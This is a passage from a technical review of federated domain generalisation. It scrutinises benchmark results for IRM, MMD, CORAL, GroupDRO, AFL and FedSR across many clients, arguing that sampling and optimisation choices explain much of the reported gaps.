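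The IWildCam rows are closer to the WILDS results, where CORAL was also slightly ahead of ERM with pooled data and IRM was far behind. IRM trails ERM by about ten points whether the data is pooled or split at λ = 1, so splitting didn't widen the gap. CORAL and MMD are 5 and 4 points ahead of ERM with pooled data, but ten points behind with split data. Federated scores for all of them are much higher in the conference version, perhaps partly because it uses 100 clients and the preprint used 243, but the gap at λ = 1 is still 10 to 11 points. At λ = 0.1, ERM reaches 24.5% and the best of the adapted methods reaches 19.8%. SCAFFOLD, which only corrects for client drift, reaches 25.5%.

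If training hasn't converged, a method that learns more slowly will score lower after a fixed number of rounds, even if it would have caught up later. This could explain some of the penalties' deficit on IWildCam. The deficit would still matter to a hospital network that can run only a limited number of communication rounds, but it would be weak evidence about whether the penalties find better features.

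### Camelyon17, FEMNIST and Py150

The differences are small here. The table gives the conference version's accuracies in per cent. Camelyon17 has no scores for the penalties at λ = 0, because each client would hold slides from only one hospital.

| Dataset | Data | ERM | IRM | MMD | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | pooled | 90.3 | 91.2 | 92.2 | 94.0 |
| Camelyon17 | λ = 1 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
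| Camelyon17 | λ = 0.1 | 95.0 | 95.2 | 94.7 | 94.9 |
| FEMNIST | pooled | 85.4 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| FEMNIST | λ = 1 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 84.3 | 84.0 |
| FEMNIST | λ = 0.1 | 83.8 | 82.2 | 83.2 | 83.6 |
| FEMNIST | λ = 0 | 83.4 | 82.1 | 82.9 | 85.1 |
| Py150 | pooled | 68.3 | 67.7 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| Py150 | λ = 1 | 68.3 | 65.5 | 62.7 | 65.1 |
| Py150 | λ = 0.1 | 65.0 | 65.3 | 62.9 | 65.0 |
| Py150 | λ = 0 | 64.1 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 63.9 |

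On Camelyon17, CORAL loses its lead over ERM because ERM catches up. With pooled data, CORAL leads by 3.7 points, more than the variation between runs (0.7 points for CORAL and 0.9 for ERM). When the data is split at λ = 1, CORAL gains 0.8 points and ERM gains 4.6, so they tie. Averaging the models of 100 clients seems to have given ERM the same benefit that CORAL provided with pooled data. IRM and MMD also lead ERM with pooled data, but by less than their own variation between runs.

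Camelyon17 is also much easier here than in WILDS, where pooled ERM reached 70.3% on the unseen hospital. With accuracy already at 95%, a penalty can add little, so the tie is weak evidence about harder cases.

The only FEMNIST result that favours a penalty is at λ = 0, where CORAL is 1.7 points ahead of ERM, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.1. A local CORAL penalty should work best at this setting, because each client has about 26 complete writers with some 285 images each, while at λ = 1 each client has about three images from each of 2,586 writers. But MMD compares the same pairs of writers and does no better than ERM. There is also no gap between known and unseen writers, so it is unclear what CORAL could have fixed.

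On Py150, the penalties are behind ERM with pooled data and mostly stay behind. The largest deficit is 5.6 points, for MMD at λ = 1, and the only lead is 0.3 points, for IRM at λ = 0.1. The gap closes at λ = 0.1 because ERM loses 3.3 points between λ = 1 and λ = 0.1, while the penalised models hardly change.

In the preprint, MMD was the best of the three at λ = 0, with 65.7% against 64.1% for ERM. In the conference version, ERM's score is the same but MMD is the worst, with 61.0%. Standard deviations on Py150 are at most 0.3 points, so chance variation between runs can't explain MMD's drop of almost five points. Something in the setup must have changed, and its effect was larger than the effect the benchmark is meant to measure.

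### Three penalties with almost the same score

IRM, MMD and CORAL have nearly identical scores in several settings. They compute quite different things, so their scores should differ if each one hurt the model in its own way. In the conference version, all three score about 85.6% on PACS at λ = 0.1. In the preprint, all three have a macro F1 of 0.0718 on IWildCam at λ = 1, while on PACS at λ = 1, MMD and CORAL both have an accuracy of 0.8150 and IRM has 0.8156.

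These digits also show which images the PACS models were tested on. The preprint lists cartoons and sketches as the training domains, art paintings as the validation domain and "Painting" as the test domain. PACS has no second painting domain, so the test domain should be the photographs. To four decimal places, 0.8150 and 0.8156 are the scores for 1,361 and 1,362 correct answers on the 1,670 photographs. No whole number of correct answers on the 2,048 art paintings gives either score.

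At λ = 1, models trained with three different penalties got the same number of photographs right, to within one. The simplest explanation is that the penalties had almost no effect on training, and that the six-point gap to ERM comes from something else the three methods share.

The learning rate is not the cause, at least in the preprint, whose hyperparameter table lists the same optimiser and learning rate for ERM and the penalties on each dataset (for example, Adam with $3\times10^{-5}$ on PACS). The penalty weights are also fixed, at 100 for IRM, 1 for MMD and 1 for CORAL (10 on IWildCam), and are the same in pooled and federated training. This setup favours the penalties less than DomainBed's did, since a search over weights could have chosen a weaker penalty for the clients and brought the scores nearer to ERM's.

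The table also lists 500 "penalty anneal" iterations, which may be why IRM had no effect on PACS. In the usual IRM code, the penalty weight stays at 1 for that many steps and then jumps to its full value. With batches of 32, a client with 50 images takes two steps per round, or 100 steps in 50 rounds. If each client counts its own steps, the weight never reaches its full value of 100. With pooled data, the same setting would delay the full penalty for only about three of the 50 passes through the data.

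The three methods probably share the way they draw training examples. ERM can draw at random, but a penalty that compares domains needs several examples from each domain in a batch. WILDS, the library behind most of the benchmark's datasets, has a loader that first picks some domains and then takes the same number of examples from each. The WILDS versions of CORAL and IRM use this loader. On a PACS client at λ = 0.1, equal sampling would fill half of every batch with the same two or three images, and each would count about 20 times as much as an image from the main domain. The model would soon memorise them, with or without a penalty.

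Equal sampling would explain why the preprint's penalised models get so much worse between λ = 1 and λ = 0.1 while ERM gets better. Fish also falls, from 85.0% to 63.1%. Equal sampling is a weaker explanation for the gap at λ = 1, because 19 cartoons and 31 sketches are already fairly balanced. GroupDRO scored 94.0% at λ = 1 and 94.4% at λ = 0.1, so if sampling is the cause, GroupDRO must have drawn its batches differently.

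The code's documentation doesn't describe how clients draw their batches. According to it, most new methods only need to replace the function that performs one training step, and they inherit the rest from the ERM class. An easy, direct test would be to set β to 0 in the penalised methods, change nothing else, and see whether the score returns to ERM's. Koh and colleagues ran a similar control for CivilComments with pooled data and found that sampling explained nearly the whole gain. None of the benchmark's 14 methods is such a control. Until someone runs one, the ten-point deficits on PACS and IWildCam show that these implementations do badly on many clients, but not that matching features or slopes is harmful.

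The benchmark also leaves out some informative cases. The conference version has no scores for the penalties on IWildCam at λ = 0, although splitting 243 cameras among 100 clients gives each client two or three, enough to compute every penalty. It also has no IRM scores for single-domain clients, although they can compute the IRMv1 penalty.

### More clients and fewer rounds

Bai and colleagues also varied the number of clients on PACS from 1 to 200, with 50 rounds and one local pass per round. The adapted methods lost a lot of accuracy with about 10 or more clients, even at λ = 1, while ERM's accuracy stayed roughly the same.

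The fixed budget may be part of the reason. Fifty passes through the data take the same total computation however many clients share it, but more clients means fewer consecutive steps. With batches of 32, one computer takes about 7,800 consecutive steps. With 100 clients, each takes about 100 in parallel, and the results are averaged. ERM evidently needs few steps to adapt its network to PACS. A penalised objective may need more, which would partly explain why it does worse as the number of clients grows.

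In the second experiment, Bai and colleagues kept 100 clients and the same total computation, but used fewer communication rounds with longer local training in each. As the number of rounds fell, most methods improved and then got worse, with the best results at about 10 rounds, or five local passes per round. In theory, frequent communication is better for accuracy on the training domains, but they suggest that infrequent communication may act as regularisation, similar to early stopping. If so, plain training on PACS does best in a setting where, by the algebra, a local IRMv1 penalty has less effect.

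They recommend that future evaluations use 50 to 100 clients, but some later work still uses a simpler setup. In *Federated Domain Generalization with Data-free On-server Matching Gradient* (2025), each client is a separate domain, and the domain generalisation datasets, PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome, have four domains each.

### An earlier comparison, with data augmentation

Back de Luca, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning with Data Augmentation*, ran the IRM experiment that the benchmark leaves out. In their Fed-IRM, each client has one domain, adds the IRMv1 penalty for that domain to its loss, and sends only its model. They trained on images of digits rotated by 0 to 60 degrees and tested on digits rotated by 75 degrees. They also randomly rotated each training image by up to 45 degrees more. Fed-IRM's accuracy at 75 degrees was 91.1% when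 clients communicated after every step, but 11%, about chance for ten digits, with the 200 local steps per round used for all other methods. FedAvg reached 98.0% with 200 steps.

The algebra predicts a drop, but not one this large. With many local steps, Fed-IRM should have scored close to FedAvg, and its 11% suggests that optimisation failed. Back de Luca and colleagues report that the penalty was very sensitive and hard to tune locally, and that the local updates represented the overall IRM objective poorly even in early rounds. The model may have reduced a heavy, noisy penalty by shrinking all its predictions towards zero. One-step Fed-IRM's score of 91.1% is also odd, because it should match pooled IRM's 98.3%. Back de Luca and colleagues dropped IRM from their other federated experiments.

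Even with pooled data, IRM had little advantage over ERM to preserve. Without augmentation, it led by 2.4 points on the rotated digits (95.6% against 93.2%). Random rotations of up to 15, 30 and 45 degrees reduced that lead to 0.6, 0.2 and 0 points, so the penalty gave no benefit once the training images covered the test angle.

Their results for V-REx bear more directly on the question, because they tested it both ways on natural images. After 200 ordinary local steps, each client's update goes to the server, which gives more weight to updates from clients with above-average risk. PACS has 12 clients here, four for each of three training domains, with sketches as the test domain. OfficeHome contains everyday objects in four styles, and the test domain is clip art. "Weak" augmentation crops and flips the images, and "moderate" augmentation also changes their colours. Test accuracies in per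 cent were:

| Dataset | Augmentation | ERM, pooled | V-REx, pooled | FedAvg | V-REx, federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | none | 50.9 | 52.9 | 71.9 | 69.7 |
| PACS | weak | 54.2 | 62.8 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| PACS | moderate | 71.4 | 72.9 | 80.4 | 78.6 |
| OfficeHome | none | 38.0 | 38.8 | 35.1 | 33.5 |
| OfficeHome | weak | 36.8 | 40.7 | 37.4 | 35.7 |
| OfficeHome | moderate | 41.1 | 41.5 | 40.0 | 39.2 |

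V-REx beats ERM in all six pooled comparisons and trails FedAvg in all six federated ones. Most of the gaps are under four points and Back de Luca and colleagues don't report variation between runs, so any single comparison is weak evidence. The consistent reversal is harder to attribute to chance. It can't be due to clients lacking other domains to compare with, since V-REx needs only one risk from each client. The long local runs are a more likely cause, because the client has already spent 200 steps minimising its own plain loss by the time the server reweights its update.

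Plain training again did better on PACS with split data than with pooled data, by 21 points without augmentation. Back de Luca and colleagues, like Bai and colleagues, suspect that averaging models acts as a regulariser. The test domain and network differ from the benchmark's, so the effect isn't limited to one setup. But it didn't appear on OfficeHome, where FedAvg mostly scored slightly below pooled ERM.

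Augmentation helped more than any change of objective. It raised FedAvg's accuracy from 71.9% to 80.4% on PACS, from 35.1% to 40.0% on OfficeHome and from 90.1% to 98.0% on the rotated digits. Each client can apply it alone, however few domains it has. On the digits, it also made long local training much less harmful. With only two communication rounds, FedAvg scored 71.0% without augmentation and 97.4% with rotations of up to 45 degrees. But someone has to know in advance what will vary. Blurring the digits, which doesn't change their angle, lowered FedAvg's accuracy from 90.1% to 86.9%. Hospitals that expect new scanners to differ in contrast could vary the contrast of their training images, but that would not help with differences they had not anticipated.

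## The 100-client benchmark: tests on known groups

The penalties keep their advantage over ERM on CelebA and CivilComments, the benchmark's two datasets with known groups. IRM, MMD and CORAL beat ERM with pooled data, and in most cases they beat it by a wider margin with 100 clients. However, methods that do not match features also do well on CelebA, and the training examples for the penalised models may have been sampled differently from those for ERM.

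CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, grouped by gender, and the task is to recognise hair colour. CivilComments is the WILDS dataset of toxic comments, grouped by the people they mention.

### What the scores measure

The scores on both datasets are almost certainly accuracies on the worst-served group, although Bai and colleagues label them "test accuracy". On CelebA at λ = 0, FedProx scored 0.000 in every run. A model could score zero on its worst group just by never predicting blond hair, but with two classes, an average accuracy of zero would mean it got every photograph wrong. On CivilComments, pooled ERM scored 54.1%, which is close to its worst-group accuracy in WILDS (56.0%) and far from its average accuracy there (92.2%).

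*Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) describes the scoring rule for CivilComments. The rule splits the comments about each of eight demographic identities into toxic and non-toxic, which gives 16 groups, and the score is the lowest accuracy on any group. The 100-client benchmark also has 16 training domains for this dataset, which are probably the same groups.

The domains of CelebA are less clear. Bai and colleagues describe gender as the domain label and list two domains in their results, but their summary of the datasets lists four, which would be the combinations of gender and hair colour. The difference matters because few of the men in CelebA are blond, so a model can have a high average accuracy and still misclassify most blond men. A method that distinguishes only men from women has no direct way to correct this.

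### The leads and how they change

The table gives the conference version's scores in per cent, with each penalty's lead over ERM in brackets.

| Dataset | Data | ERM | IRM | MMD | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | pooled | 76.9 | 89.1 (+12.2) | 83.5 (+6.6) | 85.2 (+8.3) |
| CelebA | λ = 1 | 60.6 | 70.6 (+10.0) | 80.9 (+20.3) | 81.3 (+20.7) |
| CelebA | λ = 0.1 | 51.7 | 73.7 (+22.0) | 76.6 (+24.9) | 78.2 (+26.5) |
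| CivilComments | pooled | 54.1 | 64.1 (+10.0) | 65.2 (+11.1) | 58.5 (+4.4) |
| CivilComments | λ = 1 | 35.9 | 58.7 (+22.8) | 63.4 (+27.5) | 51.5 (+15.6) |
| CivilComments | λ = 0.1 | 34.7 | 53.4 (+18.7) | 61.3 (+26.6) | 46.3 (+11.6) |

Eleven of the twelve leads over ERM are larger on split data than on pooled data. The exception is IRM on CelebA at λ = 1. Every penalised model scored lower on split data, so the leads grew only because ERM's score fell further. ERM lost 16 to 25 points, while MMD lost 2 to 7.

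Most of these leads are much larger than the variation between runs. CORAL's leads on CivilComments are the least certain, with standard deviations of 6 points at λ = 1 and 8 at λ = 0.1. A model with a large lead can still classify poorly. On CivilComments, the best split model misclassifies more than a third of the worst group's comments, and CORAL at λ = 0.1 misclassifies more than half.

On CelebA, the growth in the penalties' lead depends on ERM's pooled score, which is uncertain. Bai and colleagues give this dataset an $R_{\text{DG}}$ of 0.661, which is the ratio of ERM's score without test-domain data in training to its score with such data. The second score cannot exceed 100%, so the first was at most 66.1%, more than ten points below the 76.9% in the results table. The ratio uses only a fifth of the test images, so chance may explain some of the difference. If 66.1% were the right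 baseline, the pooled leads would be 17 to 23 points. Splitting the data would then have increased the leads of MMD and CORAL by only about 2 to 8 points and reduced IRM's. The penalties would still be well ahead of ERM on 100 clients.

### A remark that contradicts the results

In the conference version, Bai and colleagues' results table shows that eight of the 13 methods other than ERM beat it on CelebA at λ = 1, and nine at λ = 0.1. Yet they write in Remark 4.5 that only FedDG, a method designed for federated domain generalisation, did so. At λ = 1, FedDG scores 56.1%, below ERM's 60.6%. At λ = 0.1, it leads ERM by 1.4 points, with a standard deviation of 11.

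An appendix table of gaps to ERM matches the results rather than the remark. On CelebA, the best adapted method leads ERM by 26.5 points and FedDG leads it by 1.4. The same table contains an error on CivilComments, where it lists a lead of 26.6 points for both the methods for client differences and the adapted methods. In the results table, the best method for client differences leads by only 12.7 points.

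The preprint has no results for CelebA that would explain the remark. On CivilComments, which it does cover, Bai and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They noted that the methods adapted from pooled training did best there, and suggested that such methods may cope better with subpopulation shift.

The pooled scores on CivilComments are the same in both versions, but the split scores changed. CORAL fell from 61.2% to 51.5% at λ = 1 and from 60.9% to 46.3% at λ = 0.1. Part of this fall could be because the preprint reported the best of four runs, while the later version reports the mean of three. In the preprint, all three penalties lead ERM by 27 points at λ = 0.1, so the leads grow in both versions.

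### Why ERM falls so far

On CivilComments, ERM loses 18 points between pooled data and λ = 1, and only one more between λ = 1 and λ = 0.1. At λ = 1 every client has the same mix of groups, so differences between clients can't explain the 18-point loss. Training may have been too short, since the clients communicated for only ten rounds and each held about a hundredth of the comments.

Short training hurts the worst group more than the average. Suppose the rarer of two labels makes up a tenth of the data. The model's features turn each example into a score with a normal distribution and variance 1, with mean $\mu$ for the rarer label and $-\mu$ for the other. Better features have a larger $\mu$. A model that maximises average accuracy predicts the rarer label only when the score is above

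$$t = \frac{\ln 9}{2\mu},$$

and its accuracy on the rarer label is $P(Z < \mu - t)$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. A model trained on equal numbers of both labels puts the threshold at 0, so its accuracy on the rarer label is $P(Z<\mu)$.

| Features | Plain sampling | Balanced sampling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu = 1.5$ | 78% | 93% | 15 points |
| $\mu = 1$ | 46% | 84% | 38 points |

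When the features get worse, both models lose accuracy on the rarer label, but the plainly sampled model loses far more. The gap between them more than doubles, although neither model uses a penalty. As $\mu$ approaches 0, accuracy on the rarer label approaches 0% with plain sampling and 50% with balanced sampling. The penalised models' leads over ERM on CelebA and CivilComments grow in the same way, so balanced sampling could produce them if the penalised models used it and ERM did not.

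### Did the penalised models draw balanced batches?

As on PACS and IWildCam, the penalised models may have used the WILDS group loader with its default setting. According to the WILDS guide *Get started*, this loader by default picks all groups with equal probability, "which upweights minority groups as a result", while ERM uses a standard loader that shuffles all the training examples. The `uniform_over_groups` setting can turn off equal sampling.

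The code documentation for *Benchmarking Algorithms for Domain Generalization in Federated Learning* does not specify which data loader each method uses, so the evidence for balanced batches is indirect.

The preprint's CivilComments scores support it, because they are tied as closely as those on PACS and IWildCam. At λ = 0.1, IRM, MMD and CORAL all have a worst-group accuracy of 0.6093, and at λ = 1, MMD and CORAL both have 0.6121. The penalised models trail ERM on PACS but lead it on CivilComments. Balanced sampling could explain this difference, because on CivilComments it gives more weight to the groups that determine the score.

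The pooled scores are also no better than balanced sampling alone would give. Koh and colleagues reached 66.2% on CivilComments with balanced groups and no penalty, compared with the benchmark's 65.2% for MMD, 64.1% for IRM and 58.5% for CORAL.

If the benchmark's domains are the 16 scoring groups, the penalties are also poorly suited to the task. Each group would contain only toxic or only non-toxic comments, as with the four groups in WILDS. MMD and CORAL would therefore make the two kinds of comment harder to tell apart, and only features that separate them perfectly would satisfy IRM's condition.

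The practical penalty, IRMv1, can even favour a useless model in such a group. Let $z$ be the log-odds that the model gives to "toxic". For a toxic comment, the slope in the penalty is

$$-\frac{z}{1+e^{z}}.$$

In a group where every comment is toxic, a model that gives each comment an 88% chance of being toxic ($z = 2$) classifies them all correctly but gets a penalty of 0.057, while a model that gives each a 50% chance ($z = 0$) gets no penalty.

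Some results fit the sampling explanation less well. In the conference version, the three penalties no longer tie on CivilComments, with scores from 46.3% to 61.3% at λ = 0.1. If all three shared a sampler, the penalties or their settings must have caused these differences. On CelebA, balanced sampling would help blond men directly only if the domains are the four combinations of gender and hair colour. Fish also needs to know which domain each example comes from. It scored 88.3% on CelebA with pooled data, but with 100 clients it fell to 14.4% at λ = 1 and 7.2% at λ = 0.1. If Fish also drew balanced batches, they did not prevent this drop.

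### GroupDRO and agnostic federated learning

The benchmark includes two methods that change the weights of groups and leave the features alone. GroupDRO minimises the loss under the worst possible weighting of the groups:

$$\min_\theta \max_{q} \ \sum_{d=1}^{D} q_d\, \ell_d(\theta),$$

where $\ell_d$ is the loss on group $d$, and the weights $q_d$ are non-negative and add up to 1. For a fixed model, the worst weighting puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. In practice the weights shift gradually towards that group as training proceeds.

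Agnostic federated learning (AFL) has the same objective, but in its original form each client is one group and the clients communicate after every step. Bai and colleagues adapted it to clients that contain several groups and train for longer between communications. One round goes as follows.

1. The server sends the model and the group weights to all clients.
2. Each client takes several gradient steps on its own data, with each group's loss multiplied by that group's weight.
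3. The server averages the models and sends the result back.
4. Each client computes the new model's loss on each of its groups and sends these numbers to the server.
5. The server raises the weights of the groups with high losses and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

The benchmark's GroupDRO runs inside each client, so it can only shift weight between groups within that client. AFL keeps one set of weights for the whole network, so it also works when each client has only one group. The table compares both with the best penalty and with SCAFFOLD, which corrects client drift but does not match features or reweight groups.

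| Dataset | λ | ERM | Best penalty | GroupDRO | AFL | SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 1 | 60.6 | 81.3 (CORAL) | 81.1 | 81.1 | 72.8 |
| CelebA | 0.1 | 51.7 | 78.2 (CORAL) | 76.1 | 83.4 | 77.6 |
| CelebA | 0 | 44.6 | – | – | 82.8 | 80.0 |
| CivilComments | 1 | 35.9 | 63.4 (MMD) | 47.5 | 55.2 | 38.9 |
| CivilComments | 0.1 | 34.7 | 61.3 (MMD) | 47.4 | 47.4 | 37.6 |
| CivilComments | 0 | 32.5 | – | – | 43.5 | 33.2 |

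On CelebA, matching features is unnecessary. AFL ties with CORAL at λ = 1 and beats it by five points at λ = 0.1. It also reaches 82.8% at λ = 0, where the local MMD and CORAL penalties have nothing to compare. This result suggests that AFL used four groups. Men as a group are easy because most are not blond, so weighting by gender alone would not single out the blond men.

SCAFFOLD's scores suggest a second cause. On CelebA, its score rises from 72.8% to 80.0% as the clients become more different, while ERM's falls from 60.6% to 44.6%. At λ = 0.1, SCAFFOLD's drift correction helps about as much as any of the penalties. A large part of ERM's deficit on this dataset therefore comes from federated optimisation, and the penalties' lead over ERM does not show that they found features that work equally well for every group.

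The CivilComments results support a penalty more strongly. MMD is 8 points ahead of AFL at λ = 1 and 14 ahead at λ = 0.1, and SCAFFOLD barely improves on ERM. But AFL updates its weights only once per round, or ten times in total on this dataset, and GroupDRO also has to learn its weights during training. MMD's balanced sampling gives the small groups their full weight from the first batch. With so few rounds, that alone could put MMD ahead, even if its penalty did nothing.

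### More text, with fewer clients

The closest evidence on text outside the benchmark is in Guo and Yang's *Communication-Efficient Federated Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024). They split CivilComments between four clients by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions Black identity, and trained DistilBERT, the same kind of language model as in the benchmark. They compared several ways of reweighting clients but did not test penalties that match features.

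Their best method, FGDRO-KL, is a softer version of GroupDRO. With $N$ clients and losses $\ell_i$, it minimises

$$\tau \ln\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{\ell_i/\tau}\Big),$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly high losses count. The gradient is an average of the clients' gradients in which client $i$ has the weight $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$ divided by the mean of these exponentials over all clients. With two clients, losses of 0.2 and 0.6 and $\tau = 0.4$, the weights are about 0.54 and 1.46. A very large $\tau$ makes all weights equal, and a very small one puts nearly all the weight on the worst client.

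Unlike AFL, FGDRO-KL lets the weights change during local training. Each client keeps a running average of its own loss and a running estimate of the mean exponential. The server averages only the second number between rounds, so the clients don't have to wait for the server before adjusting their weights. The main results on CivilComments, in per cent, were:

| Method | Worst group | Average over groups |
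|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 64.2 | 76.4 |
| SCAFFOLD | 64.4 | 76.3 |
| DRFA (server sets the weights) | 63.3 | 74.1 |
| FGDRO-CVaR (only the clients with the highest losses count) | 66.9 | 75.7 |
| FGDRO-KL | 69.2 | 77.3 |

FGDRO-KL gains 5 points on the worst group, with standard deviations of at most 0.2, and loses nothing on average. DRFA, an earlier method that updates the weights only when clients communicate, does slightly worse than FedAvg. Whether reweighting helps here therefore depends on the algorithm.

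FedAvg's 64.2% is more surprising, because the benchmark's ERM scored 32.5% on the same dataset at λ = 0. The division into clients may explain much of the difference. In Guo and Yang's algorithms, the server gives each client equal weight. If their FedAvg does the same, having one client per group balances the groups. In the benchmark, larger groups receive more clients, so averaging the clients preserves the imbalance. Guo and Yang's clients also communicated every 32 steps for 20,000 steps, or 625 rounds, compared with ten in the benchmark. In Guo and Yang's setup, plain training scores slightly higher than MMD does on the benchmark's 100 clients.

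Guo and Yang also trained a GPT-2 language model on the Pile, a large text collection, with each of the 17 domains on a separate client. The log-perplexity on the worst domain (lower is better) was 8.09 for FedAvg and 7.93 for FGDRO-KL, but 3.61 for a version of FGDRO-KL that uses the Adam optimiser for local steps. Nearly all of the improvement over FedAvg came with the switch to Adam. A log-perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3,000 equally likely tokens, so the models trained without Adam had learned too little for reweighting to shift much performance between domains.

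### Groups whose clients are rarely online

A group can also do badly because its clients rarely take part in training. AFL does not address this, since its server must be able to reach and weight every client. *FEDERAGE* (Rahimi and Kalogerias, 2026) proposes a method for cases where the server doesn't know how often each client will respond. In its introductory example, three clients take part with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.05, and FedAvg fits the first three at the expense of the other two.

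Their method, FedeRage, mixes the average loss with the average of the worst losses, known as the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR):

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell).$$

$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$ is the mean of the worst share $\alpha$ of the losses, and $\gamma$ sets the mix between it and the mean of all losses. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the worst tenth of the losses get a weight of 5.5 and the rest get 0.5. A client that is rarely online tends to have high losses because the model has seldom trained on its data, so its updates get more weight when it responds.

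FedeRage sets the weights from the losses, so a phone would not need a label for its data's domain. Each client stores one extra number. Like AFL and GroupDRO, the method does not match features. Rahimi and Kalogerias report better accuracy and fairness than earlier methods on three benchmarks with dissimilar clients. Their convergence proof covers only convex losses, so it does not apply to neural networks such as those in the 100-client benchmark. The bound also grows in proportion to $(1-\gamma)+\gamma/\alpha$, the factor that equals 5.5 in the example, so stronger protection for rare clients weakens the guarantee on training speed.

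## Methods that match features across clients

The 100-client benchmark ran MMD and CORAL inside each client, so it did not test a penalty that compares one client with another. Several newer methods make some form of that comparison. None of the methods below sends CORAL's covariance matrices or MMD's kernel averages directly, although sending the covariance matrices would add less than a tenth to what a client already sends. Instead, they send other information or try to avoid sending anything extra.

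### A common reference

Two hospitals whose features both match a third distribution also match each other. FedADG, a method from 2021, uses this to avoid comparing clients directly. A generative network supplies a reference distribution $q$, and each client pulls its features towards it by adversarial training. A discriminator $D$ learns to tell reference samples from the client's features, while the featuriser $\Phi$ learns to make them indistinguishable. In its standard form, the added loss is

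$$\min_\Phi \max_D \ \mathbb{E}_{u\sim q}[\log D(u)] + \mathbb{E}_x[\log(1-D(\Phi(x)))].$$

With the best possible discriminator, the adversarial objective equals twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, minus $\ln 4$. The square root of that divergence is a distance, so two clients that are each within 0.1 of the reference are within 0.2 of each other. Clients exchange networks but not features. The method needs extra networks that train against one another, which Nguyen, Torr and Lim, in *FedSR*, consider overly complicated in practice.

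Their own method, FedSR, needs no discriminator. For an input $x$, the network outputs a mean and a variance, and the features $z$ are a random draw from the normal distribution $p(z|x)$ with those values. Client $i$ adds two terms to its loss, each with its own weight:

$$\ell_i^{\text{L2R}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|z\|^2, \qquad \ell_i^{\text{CMI}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\text{KL}\big[p(z|x)\,\|\,r(z|y)\big].$$

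KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For each label $y$, $r(z|y)$ is a normal distribution whose mean and variance are also trained. A client can compute both terms from its own data, even if it has only one domain, and sends only its model.

Nguyen and colleagues connect the second term to alignment with two inequalities, which both follow from one identity:

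$$\ell_i^{\text{CMI}} = I_i(x;z\,|\,y) + \mathbb{E}_y\,\text{KL}\big[p_i(z|y)\,\|\,r(z|y)\big].$$

The first part is the information that the features contain about the image beyond its label. The second is the distance between the client's features for a label and the reference for that label. Neither can be negative, so a small total makes both small, and clients that share $r$ then have similar features for each label. Because the method matches features separately for each label, it does not penalise a referral centre for having more sick patients.

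The argument holds only if $r$ is the same on every client, which is true only at the start of a round. Suppose one feature averages 1 for diseased scans in one hospital and 3 in another, all variances are 1, and $r$ starts with a mean of 2. The penalty is then 0.5 at each hospital. A hospital can lower it by moving its features towards 2, as intended, or by moving the mean of its copy of $r$ to its own average of 1 or 3, which does not bring the two hospitals' features any closer. When the server averages the two copies, the mean of $r$ is back at 2 and the penalty returns. Taking few local steps limits this effect. Nguyen and colleagues used five per round, though they report almost identical results with 100.

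The case for the first term is weaker. If $q$ is a normal distribution around zero with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, then, up to a constant,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z\|^2 = 2\sigma^2\big(H(p_i) + \text{KL}[p_i\,\|\,q]\big),$$

where $p_i$ is the distribution of the client's features and $H$ is its entropy, or spread. If the entropy hardly changes in training, a smaller norm means features closer to $q$. But the easiest way to reduce the norm is to shrink all the features, which reduces the entropy as well. If the classifier's weights grow to match, the predictions stay the same, as they would in IRMv1 without its fixed classifier, and any trace of the scanner is as easy to read as before. (Weight decay, which Nguyen and colleagues used on the larger datasets, discourages such large weights.)

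Yet the norm penalty accounts for most of the improvement over FedAvg in their experiments. Each client held one whole domain, so there were three to five clients. On PACS, FedAvg averaged 80.3%, the norm penalty alone 83.1%, the second term alone 81.7%, and both together 83.7%. On OfficeHome, the second term alone was no better than FedAvg. These results are at least as consistent with ordinary regularisation as with alignment.

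FedSR beat FedAvg by 2.2 points on rotated digits, 3.4 on PACS, 1.4 on OfficeHome and 1.7 on DomainNet. With pooled data, CORAL beat ERM by about one point on DomainNet, in tests that followed the same protocol. On these numbers, a federated method keeps, and perhaps exceeds, the small advantage that feature matching has with pooled data.

### FedSR and FedADG in other hands

The gains mostly shrink when other researchers run the methods. Liao, Xie and colleagues tested both methods against FedAvg in *Federated Domain Generalization with Decision Insight Matrix*, first with one client per domain and then with each domain spread over ten clients. The table lists their accuracies, in per cent, beside those from the FedSR paper.

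| Dataset | Clients | Tested by | FedAvg | FedADG | FedSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 5 | Nguyen and colleagues | 94.5 | 96.0 | 96.7 |
| Rotated digits | 5 | Liao and colleagues | 94.8 | 95.0 | 94.7 |
| Rotated digits | 50 | Liao and colleagues | 91.0 | 92.7 | 92.4 |
| PACS | 3 | Nguyen and colleagues | 80.3 | 81.2 | 83.7 |
| PACS | 3 | Liao and colleagues | 83.1 | 83.3 | 83.7 |
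| PACS | 30 | Liao and colleagues | 76.8 | 77.9 | 78.1 |
| OfficeHome | 3 | Nguyen and colleagues | 67.9 | 68.4 | 69.3 |
| OfficeHome | 3 | Liao and colleagues | 68.9 | 68.9 | 69.3 |
| OfficeHome | 30 | Liao and colleagues | 67.6 | 67.2 | 65.8 |

On PACS with three clients, FedSR has the same score in both papers, but its lead over FedAvg falls from 3.4 points to half a point because FedAvg scores higher in the second paper. With 100 clients, Liao and colleagues found that both methods scored lower than FedAvg. They suggest that distributions become harder to align as the number of clients grows.

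FedSR did far worse in the 100-client benchmark of Bai and colleagues, scoring between 54% and 64% on PACS, compared with about 95% for FedAvg.

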